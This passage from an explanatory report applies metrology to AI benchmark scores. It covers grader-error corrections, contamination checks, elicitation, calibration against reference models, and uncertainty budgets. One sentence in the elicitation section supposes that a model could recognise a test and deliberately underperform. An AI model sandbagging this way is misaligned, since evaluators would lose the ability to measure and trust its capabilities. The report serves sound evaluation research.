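Even with a perfectly matched pair, the gap in scores measures only the benefit of having seen those particular items. Practice at the general style of question raises both scores, so the gap doesn't reflect it. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the old items were absent from training, because a model can store an item without using it to answer, as Braun notes. The new items may also have leaked, which is one reason HLE's developers keep a private set for such comparisons.

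Small effects are also hard to detect. Each set contains different items, so the random error from choosing them doesn't cancel as it does when two models are tested on the same items. With 1,000 items in each set and scores near 80%, the minimum detectable difference is about 5 points.

### Errors by model graders

A language model that grades answers will pass some wrong ones and fail some correct ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it fails. Doctors use both terms for diagnostic tests, and epidemiologists have had a correction for such errors since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978.

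Suppose the model's true rate of correct answers is t. The grader passes a share t × sensitivity by marking correct answers properly, and a further share (1 − t) × (1 − specificity) by accepting wrong ones. The observed pass rate is the sum:

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in t gives

observed = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

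and solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader passes 70% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimated share of correct answers is 0.40/0.65, or 61.5%. At that rate, 615 of 1,000 answers would be correct. The grader would pass about 584 of those and about 116 of the 385 wrong ones, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% pass rate.

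The direction of this bias depends on the model's true rate. The same grader overstates any true rate below about 86%, because there are more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake, and understates any rate above that. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made its grading more robust on several benchmarks that August, the ranking stayed largely the same but scores rose slightly, so the earlier grading errors had probably lowered scores on balance.

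#### How uncertain the correction is

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the variance of the corrected score is proportional to 1/J², so halving J doubles the standard error.

In the example, J is 0.65. With 1,000 graded answers, the 95% interval for the uncorrected 70% is ±2.8 points, which excludes the true value of 61.5%. The sensitivity and specificity must come from answers that people have marked. If people marked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the interval for the corrected 61.5% is about ±8 points, which is nearly three times as wide but centred on the true value.

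With only 15 of each, the interval is about ±18 points. The typical error (root mean squared error) is then about 9.1 points for the corrected score and 8.6 for the raw one, so the correction slightly increases the error. Epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that this can happen.

Fiedler measured J for two graders marking two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
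|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The lowest value has a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.25, so Mistral Large may do no better than chance on those biology answers. Dividing by 0.09 would multiply any error in the observed rate by about 11.

A grader's J can also differ between models, so correcting one model's score with the sensitivity and specificity measured on another's answers can mislead. Testers may do this because human marking is expensive. Suppose model A's true rate is 60% and model B's is 64%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but a specificity of 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, because A's wrong answers are more convincing. It passes 69.0% of A's answers and 64.4% of B's. Correcting both with A's figures gives 60.0% for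 A and 52.9% for B. This widens B's apparent deficit from 4.6 points to 7.1, even though B is the better model.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in the MMLU-Pro data, where a shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, testers shouldn't share the correction. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because the interval may be wide enough to include a damaging difference.

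#### Small sets of human labels

Another way to use human marks is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), in which people mark a small sample and the grader marks every answer, including that sample. Suppose people find that 60% of 50 answers are correct, while the grader passes 72% of the same 50 and 70% of the full set. Judging by the grader's marks, the sample was 2 points easier than the full set, so the simplest version of PPI estimates 60 + (70 − 72) = 58%. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the 2-point adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce the variance, which limits the damage from a poor grader. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals stayed close to their stated 95% reliability even when J was low. The drawback is that people have to mark some answers from every model.

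*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) examines a common shortcut in which researchers show that an LLM grader agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its raw scores as if people had given them. In simulations, this produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because a very consistent grader adds little noise, so even a slight preference for one system's style becomes statistically significant.

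In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real grader had "substantial agreement" with people but still produced a highly significant false result, even though the imagined researchers had taken care to combine several graders and have two people mark a random sample. Arawjo proposes building PPI into the usual significance tests. The accompanying software does not run with fewer than 15 human labels, a cutoff based loosely on simulations. As a rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

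All these corrections assume the human marks are correct. They also require people to mark a representative sample of answers, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for checking any automated grader. If people mark only short, clear answers, they will probably overestimate how well the grader handles long and confusing ones.

### Too little elicitation

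Bad prompts, missing tools or a small token budget can make a model fail tasks it can do. A good set-up can't supply an ability the model lacks, so too little elicitation pushes capability scores down. In the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, a tester who tested Devstral-2 only on the more elaborate scaffold would have underestimated its ability by at least 28 points.

Testers can look for a shortfall by varying the effort and checking whether the score changes. Suppose a model scores 40%, 48%, 54% and 58% as its token budget doubles from 1 million to 8 million. The score is still rising, so 58% is best treated as a lower limit. If the scores were 40%, 46%, 47% and 47%, the token budget would no longer be limiting the score. In the international hacking tests, for example, doubling the token limit made almost no difference. But a flat curve is evidence only about the setting that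 the tester varied, and the same model might gain 10 points from a better tool. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms could also produce a flat curve.

Better elicitation can also be mistaken for progress in the models. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so the scaffold may account for part of any score difference between models tested before and after that date. Running one old model on both versions of the scaffold would show how much the upgrade changes that model's score.

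Tuning a prompt on the scored items causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose a model passes each of 50 items half the time, whatever the prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best will see a score of about 63% on average, although the true rate is 50%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why, and how the score changed, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was fair.

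### Blanks, known samples and second methods

Chemists also work without knowing the true content of a sample, and several of their routine checks carry over to benchmarks.

A *blank* is a sample that contains none of the substance being measured, so any nonzero reading is an error. In an AI evaluation, a tester can submit empty or irrelevant answers to the grader, or run an agent that does nothing. Any pass reveals a fault that raises scores, and an audit of failed tasks tends to miss such faults.

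A *known sample* contains a measured amount of the substance. The simplest equivalent in an AI evaluation is to submit the reference answers, which should all pass. This would catch many parsing faults, such as the one that lowered Singapore's first GSM8K score. It wouldn't have caught the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, because the original repair uses the function names that the tests expect. The known samples also need to include independently written correct answers and wrong answers that look convincing.

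Testers can check their auditors in the same way by planting faults. If auditors find 16 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 80%. If they also find 40 real faults, there are probably about 50 real faults in total. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Braun used both kinds of check on a method for detecting contamination. The method trains a simple classifier to tell suspect items from reference items using the language model's internal activity. The classifier can succeed just because the texts differ, so Braun subtracted a placebo baseline, which serves as a blank. Estimates of this baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation in the test itself. Including that extra uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Braun also applied the method to models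 that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, and it detected nothing, so a clean result from this method is poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

Another check is to measure the same thing by a second method with different flaws. Two teams that audit an answer key separately can estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 faults and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the faults. That puts the total at about 75. Together the teams found 70, so about 5 remain.

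That estimate is too low if both teams miss the same faults. If another 30 faults require specialist knowledge that neither team has, the true total is 105, but the calculation still gives 75. The teams' close agreement suggests that few faults remain in the key, when in fact 35 do.

Model graders can share a bias in the same way. Artificial Analysis divides some of its grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce favouritism towards any one model family. This should help, but Arawjo notes that language-model graders also tend to favour long or confident answers. If all three graders do so, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

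The corrected version of HLE carries a similar risk, because language models helped to check the keys and the benchmark then tests language models. Checking with models would not reveal a wrong key that matches a common mistake among them. Where experts replaced a key after several models had agreed on a different answer, the new key was likely to raise the models' scores whether or not it was right. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues can't use the 30-to-40-point rise as independent evidence for the new keys. Specialists could provide stronger evidence by solving a random sample of the questions without seeing either key or any model's answer.

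## Can an AI evaluation be calibrated?

Blanks, known samples and second methods can show that a test is faulty, but they don't give a rule for correcting its scores. The owner of a bathroom scale can get such a rule by putting standard weights on it. AI testers would first have to find an equivalent of those weights.

### Calibration, traceability and commutability

JCGM defines *calibration* as comparing an instrument's readings with the known values of measurement standards, then using that comparison to convert later readings into results. If a scale reads 62.0 under a 60 kg weight and 82.5 under an 80 kg weight, a reading of 72.25 is halfway between them and means about 70 kg. Calibration produces a table or a curve and leaves the scale as it is. Turning a screw until the scale shows 60 for 60 kg is *adjustment*, which has its own entry in JCGM's vocabulary. The owner has to calibrate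 again after an adjustment because the old table no longer applies.

A *measurement standard*, such as a certified weight, provides a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty. The weight was itself calibrated against a more accurate standard. BIPM defines a result as having *traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. If the weight has a standard uncertainty of 0.05 kg and comparing the scale with it contributes another 0.12 kg, the combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13 kg.

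The chain for body weight ends at the kilogram, which since 2019 has been defined by a fixed value for a constant of physics. A chain can also end at something set only by agreement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.13 reference material* mentions vaccines, whose strength is stated in International Units, which were assigned by the World Health Organization and are not part of a wider system of units. A scale for AI evaluations could presumably rest on a similar agreement.

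A reference also has to behave in the instrument as ordinary samples do. Chemists call this *commutability*. IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021) says that the relation between the results of two measurement procedures should be the same for the reference as for routine samples. This is a major concern in laboratory medicine. Greg Miller's *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (2019) says that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response whether it is in the reference or in a patient's blood. Suppose two analysers agree on fresh blood, but one reads 0.6 units too high on the processed serum used as the reference. If a laboratory subtracts 0.6 from that analyser's readings to correct them, it will make every patient's result wrong.

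AI models can fail in the same way. In the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, moving from the minimal scaffold to R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by about 6 points and lowered Devstral-2's by about 28. A tester who used Qwen3-32B as the reference and the minimal scaffold as the reference procedure would subtract about 6 points from every R2E-Gym score. This correction would increase Devstral-2's error from about 28 points to about 34, measured against its score with the minimal scaffold, which the calibration was supposed to recover.

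### Calibration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" for a property of the model under test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a calibrated model as one that is right a fraction p of the time when its confidence is p. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% right, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points.

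A model can score a perfect zero on this measure by always giving its overall hit rate as its confidence, but a constant confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports they checked on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two meanings of calibration are easy to confuse because both involve checking a number against known answers, but either can hold without the other. A harness that cuts off long replies will score a model too low even if the model's confidence is well calibrated. A well-calibrated harness can also correctly measure a model that is very overconfident.

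### A frozen model as the standard

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep, is probably the nearest thing AI evaluation has to a standard weight. A reference material has to be homogeneous and stable, and copies of the model's file are identical and don't change. Each laboratory could run the same model through its own harness before testing anything new.

This would expose faults in a single laboratory's harness, as happened when three government institutes compared their Llama 3.1 scores. It would also show whether one laboratory's set-up had drifted over a year. The check is fairly sensitive because every laboratory uses the same model and items, so only the variation between runs can obscure a difference. With the variation in the earlier 198-item example, two laboratories could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points if they ran the reference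 once each, or about 2 points with four runs each.

Testing with a frozen model can't reveal errors in an answer key that every laboratory shares. It also can't reveal faults that the model never triggers. For example, a model that answers in two sentences won't reach a token limit that cuts off a reasoning model halfway through a proof.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the model's correct score. According to JCGM, a reference material without an assigned value can help check precision, but calibration and checks of trueness require an assigned value. Laboratories could agree to assign the average score from many careful testers, or the score from one designated procedure. Under BIPM's definition of traceability, some measurement procedures can serve as references, and the time when a reference was used must be recorded. For AI, that record would have to include the versions of the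 benchmark and the software.

JCGM also warns that a reference material can be used for calibration or for quality assurance in a given measurement, but not both. Once a laboratory has adjusted its harness until the frozen model scores the agreed 80%, getting 80% from that model again is no evidence that the harness works. The laboratory would need a second frozen model to check the harness.

An open model's files don't wear out, but the model becomes less useful as a reference as it grows less like the models people want to test. Closed models are worse, since a provider can withdraw one at any time, as happened to half of Sarkar's models within ten weeks. If an open model can't use tools or reason at length, it barely tests the parts of the harness that handle those tasks. Leaked items don't affect its score, because its training is over. That keeps the reference steady, but it also means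 the score can't be used to detect when newer models have memorised the answers.

The laboratories would eventually have to replace the reference. They could run the old and new references side by side for a while and transfer the scale to the new one, though each transfer would add some uncertainty.

### Items of established difficulty

Exam boards have long calibrated the questions instead. With the ability-minus-difficulty formula, a tester can include items of known difficulty in a new test as anchors. A model that passes 73% of anchors with difficulty 0 has an ability of 1. If the new items are all about equally hard and the model passes half of them, their difficulty must also be 1.

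Anchors show whether a new edition of a benchmark is harder than the old one. They can also reveal broken items. If every strong model now fails a question that was easy last year, something is probably wrong with the question. But anchors would not reveal a fault that affects all items equally. If a harness garbles one reply in ten regardless of the question, the model will appear less able.

Leaks do more damage to anchors than to a frozen model. Suppose the anchors get into a new model's training data. The model's true ability is still 1, but it passes 88% of the anchors, so the tester estimates its ability as 2. Since the model passes half of the new items, the tester gives those a difficulty of 2 instead of 1. Another model that has never seen an anchor will then get too high a score on the new test, and the error spreads to every later test that uses these items as anchors. Keeping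 the anchors secret delays a leak, but testers have to show them to each model they test.

Difficulty also has to be defined relative to a group of test-takers. If testers estimate it from the results of current models, the scale depends on which models were available. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call this reference point very volatile because AI is changing so fast, and propose using people instead.

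### Human performance

Many AI papers include a human baseline, often from people who were easy to recruit. Experts in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA-Diamond, which allows a comparison with those experts on those questions but little else. The evaluation group METR rates software tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. Romero and colleagues think this is a more meaningful unit, but it covers one kind of work and a narrow sample of people.

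Their own scale refers to the whole world population. If a fraction p of all people would solve an item, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in 10 can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. The researchers took text-only questions with known human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the cognitive tests in UK Biobank, a large health study. A language model used written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more.

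The people who took these tests don't represent the world population. PISA, for example, tests only 15-year-olds. So the researchers gave a language model the question, the observed success rate and a description of the people tested, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the world population, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. They used these estimates to find the base for each ability. If the estimated success rate on items at level 3 of a rubric were 1 in 64, the base would be 4 instead of 10, and about one person in 1,000 would succeed at level 5 instead of one in 100,000.

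Where the researchers had demographic data, they checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict the full sample's. The best prompts produced low errors and mostly kept the items in order. Level 7 on one of the cognitive tests matched level 9 on TIMSS, so uncalibrated levels can be misleading. On the new scales, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

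But the check covers only the step from part of a sample to the whole sample. The most important step, from the sample to the world's population, remains untested because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world. The top of the scale is especially uncertain, since a sample of 5,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of including anyone able to solve a one-in-100,000 item. Language models also rated the items and adjusted the human results, so their errors are built into a scale for measuring language models.

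A human scale can reveal that a benchmark is much easier than its reputation suggests, and it allows comparisons between benchmarks that share no items. It can't reveal a faulty harness, because the people never used the harness. Commutability is the main worry. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same items when difficulty is measured well, for example in addition and anagrams. But models fail some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond hardly predicted models' performance.

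Human norms go out of date slowly by AI standards, though some of the school results date from 2003. The questions are public, so models may well have trained on them. This exposure matters less than it would for anchors, because testers can use the rubrics to rate new items and test models on those.

### How physicists calibrated thermometers without a standard

All three candidates need somebody to supply a correct value. Thermometry had the same problem and overcame it, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid. Converting that length to temperature requires knowing how the liquid expands as it warms, which can't be found out without a thermometer.

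Even the fixed points on a thermometer were hard to establish. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that in 1776 the boiling point of water differed by several degrees Fahrenheit among the best thermometers. The Genevan scholar Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2 °C before it boiled. Physicists eventually settled on steam at a specified pressure, which was more dependable than boiling water.

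Fixed points did not settle what a thermometer should read between them. A mercury and an alcohol thermometer that agree at 0 and 100 can read 50 and 44 in the same bath, according to NYU's lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. De Luc tried to find the true temperatures in between by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions, and mercury came closest to the temperatures he calculated. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

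In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a weaker test. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He varied things that shouldn't matter, such as the glass around the mercury, and compared the readings (in °C).

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two mercury readings |
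|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C. Regnault therefore chose air thermometers, without relying on a theory of heat or claiming to know any true temperature. His one major assumption was that a body has only one temperature at a time, so instruments that disagree can't all be right.

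Agreement didn't prove that air expands evenly, and NYU notes that Regnault never established this. His method could also have failed to produce an answer, because two types of thermometer might each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed. Support came later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature, and his experiments with James Joule connected that definition to gas thermometers. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to learn more, and then correct the standard using what they learned.

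The philosopher Eran Tal argues in *Calibration* (2017) that calibration is a kind of modelling. Scientists build a model of the whole measuring process, derive predictions from it and test them. The results of measurement are the values that make the model coherent and allow it to predict well. On this account, standards help keep many laboratories consistent, but calibration doesn't strictly need them.

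### Would Regnault's method work for capability tests?

AI testers could copy Regnault's method fairly closely, using two frozen models, one weak and one strong, in place of ice and steam. Each laboratory would run both models on its own harness, assign their scores the values 0 and 100, and place other models between them.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Third model | Third model, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
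| Harness 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50 |
| Harness 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50 |
| Harness 3 | 30% | 70% | 66% | 90 |

In this invented example, harnesses 1 and 2 agree about the third model, although they give the other two different scores. Harness 3 disagrees, just as alcohol thermometers disagree with mercury ones. Testers would need to try many models, because a scale can always be fitted to two fixed points. They could also follow Tal and predict each score from the model's ability, the items' difficulty and an effect for each harness, then check the predictions on combinations they had left out. This kind of statistical model would fail badly on the scaffolds that pushed Qwen3-32B up and Devstral-2 down, unless it included a separate effect for each pairing of model and scaffold.

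The assumption that there is a single value to measure is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Two thermometers in the same bath measure the same temperature, but two scaffolds may bring out different abilities in the same model, in which case their results need not agree. The assumption is reasonable for a narrow quantity, such as the share of a defined set of problems that a model solves with given tools and a given token limit, but it is doubtful for "coding ability" in general.

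Agreement between AI harnesses is also weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers was for Regnault. He deliberately varied the materials of his thermometers, whereas harnesses often share items, answer keys and model graders. Agreement can't reveal a shared bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. AI also has no equivalent of thermodynamics, a theory that researchers could later use to determine which of several consistent scales was right.

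Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts that repeated refinement of this kind works for questionnaires about well-being, partly because deciding what counts as well-being involves ethics. Whether a program passes its tests is much less contentious. Regnault's method therefore seems usable for narrowly defined capabilities, though it helps little with broad ones. The institutes already took a small step of this kind when they repaired their GSM8K harnesses.

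### Who could keep the standards

Somebody has to store reference models, guard unpublished items and run the comparisons. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that does part of this. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026) describes a *sequestered* testing environment, which keeps the data private so that developers can't train on them. Outside organisations can contribute a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

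The programme began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other data. A common harness and secret items remove two large sources of disagreement, but they don't amount to calibration. A fault in NIST's harness could affect every model's results, and other laboratories can't easily find it while the data stay secret. NIST could address this by giving a second institute the same items under the same secrecy.

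Most industrial countries have a national metrology institute that maintains the country's measurement standards. These institutes routinely compare physical measurements with one another and work through international bodies to keep their results comparable. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a paper from the British institute, NPL, argues that such institutes could supply reference datasets and methods for stating uncertainty, and that they have no product to sell. It also acknowledges that they work slowly, have far less money and staff than large technology companies, and probably shouldn't take on the continuing certification of AI systems. A reference model that took five years to approve would be obsolete by the time it was released, so the institutes may be better suited to maintaining methods and private test items.

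The EU AI Act gives metrology a modest formal role. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with "metrology and benchmarking authorities", among others, but it doesn't require traceability or name a reference. Article 15(3) still requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Without a common reference, two providers could declare 95% after tests of very different difficulty, and a buyer would have no way to compare them.

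Under a 2026 amendment, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow.

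## How should an evaluation state its uncertainty?

Without an agreed reference, a tester can't say how wrong a score is, but can still list what might have shifted it, estimate the size of each effect and publish the combined uncertainty. Few benchmark papers report any uncertainty. Other sciences share a method for doing this, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), and it needs little change to work for a benchmark.

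### The GUM method on a benchmark score

Suppose a model scores 80.3% on one run of the 198-item test from the earlier example. The tester wants to estimate the model's generalized accuracy, the share of all similar questions it would answer correctly with perfect marking. Laboratories use different harnesses, so the tester defines the measurand as this accuracy averaged over the harnesses that a competent laboratory might choose. The corrections and uncertainties below are invented, except for the uncertainty due to the choice of items.

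The tester starts by writing a *measurement model*, an equation that links the measurand to everything it depends on. Here a simple sum will do:

T = S + G + K + H

T is the quantity the tester wants, and S is the observed score. G corrects for the grader's mistakes, K corrects for wrong entries in the answer key, and H is the difference between an average harness and this one.

The tester next corrects the score for known biases. People re-marked a sample of the model's answers and found that the grader was too lenient by 3.0 points on balance, so G is −3.0. An audit of part of the answer key suggests that wrong entries lowered its score by 1.5 points, so K is +1.5. The tester has no reason to think that this harness raises or lowers the score, so H is 0. The best estimate is 80.3 − 3.0 + 1.5 = 78.8%. Under the GUM, testers correct a known, significant bias instead of widening the interval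 to cover it.

The observed score and each correction to it are uncertain. The tester expresses each of these uncertainties as a standard deviation in points, called a standard uncertainty, and can find it in either of two ways. One is a Type A evaluation, which uses the statistics of repeated observations. The scatter among the 198 item results gives a standard uncertainty of 2.83 points for S (rounded to 2.8 in the earlier example), and the scatter among the re-marked answers gives 2.0 points for G.

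A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as published results, a manufacturer's specification or experience. The tester has run only one harness, but judges from other laboratories' comparisons that a different one would move the score by at most 3.5 points in either direction. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the half-width divided by √3, or 2.0 points. If values near zero seemed more likely than the extremes, a triangular distribution would be more suitable, with a divisor of √6 and a result of 1.4 points. The auditors' estimate of how many wrong entries they missed gives a standard deviation of 1.0 for K.

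The tester then squares the standard uncertainties, adds the squares and takes the square root.

| Component | Correction | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items and reruns | none | Type A | 2.83 | 7.99 |
| Grader | −3.0 | Type A | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Harness | 0 | Type B | 2.02 | 4.08 |
| Answer key | +1.5 | Type B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Combined | −1.5 | | 4.13 | 17.07 |

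Adding the standard uncertainties directly would give 7.85 points, which is too pessimistic because independent errors seldom all push the same way.

To get an interval, the tester multiplies the combined uncertainty by a *coverage factor*, k. With k = 2, the interval covers about 95% of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand, if the combined distribution is close to a bell curve. The result is 78.8% ± 8.3 points (k = 2). A tester who considered only the items and reruns would have reported 80.3% ± 5.7 points.

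Publishing k matters because "± 4.1" and "± 8.3" describe the same result with different values of k. An undefined ± made the UK and US scores for Llama 3.1 hard to interpret. The right k can also be larger than 2 if a component is estimated from very few observations. For example, a standard deviation estimated from three harnesses has only two degrees of freedom. If it were the only component, a 95% interval would need a k of 4.3. In this budget the harness is one component among several, so k would rise only to about 2.03.

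#### What Type A and Type B don't mean

Type A and Type B describe how the tester evaluated an uncertainty, not whether the effect behind it is random or systematic. The grader's leniency is a systematic effect, since it would recur in every run, but the tester evaluated its uncertainty by Type A methods from a sample of re-marked answers. Conversely, a tester who can run SWE-bench Verified only once could make a Type B evaluation of a random effect by using the rerun standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for other models.

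Type A and Type B components count the same way in an uncertainty budget. A standard uncertainty of 2 points adds 4 to the total variance, whichever type it is.

A Type B figure may be little better than a guess, and a laboratory could pick a flattering one. If the tester had chosen ±1 point for the harness instead of ±3.5, the final interval would have been ±7.3. But omitting the harness amounts to choosing ±0, which is harder to defend than either figure. A published budget also lets readers substitute their own figures. A reader who finds the 4.7-point spread between the three institutes on SQuAD2.0 more realistic can use that as the standard uncertainty and get ±11.8.

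The budget also shows where more work would help. Quadrupling the number of items to 792 would narrow the interval from ±8.3 points to ±6.7, and even unlimited items would leave it at ±6.0. A perfect answer key would narrow it only to ±8.0. The easiest improvement is to redefine the measurand as performance on this particular harness, which removes the harness component and gives ±7.2, but the result then applies only to that harness.

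#### When the components are not independent

Root sum of squares works only for independent components. If two of them tend to err together, with a correlation r, the sum of squares gains an extra term:

2 × r × (first uncertainty) × (second uncertainty)

If the people who re-marked the answers relied on the same faulty key, a wrong entry would distort both G and K. With a correlation of 0.5, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0, and the interval widens to ±8.7 points.

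Correlation matters much more when a tester compares two models. The extra term is negative for a difference, so errors that shift both scores in the same direction cancel. If two models each have a combined uncertainty of 4.13 points and their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores has an uncertainty of ±11.7 points. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to ±5.2. Testing both models with the same harness doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because a harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, as R2E-Gym did.

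Double counting is a related mistake. The 2.83 points for items came from the results of a single run, so they already include the variation between reruns. A separate line for reruns would count that variation twice.

Finally, the simple sum treats the grader's leniency as a fixed shift. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead magnifies errors in the observed pass rate, which raises the uncertainty from 2.8 to 4.3 points for the grader in the earlier example. The GUM accounts for this by multiplying each standard uncertainty by a *sensitivity coefficient*, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. In the simple sum, every coefficient is 1.

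### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon probably has the best-documented uncertainty in AI evaluation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes them much faster.

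METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid human results, it uses an expert's estimate instead.

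Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives the ability-minus-difficulty formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is one hour in this example. If β were 0.5 with the same h, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

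METR calculates its intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The computer draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then refits the curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from many repetitions. In GUM terms, this is a Type A evaluation of the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks and to chance in the model's attempts.

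#### Two very wide intervals

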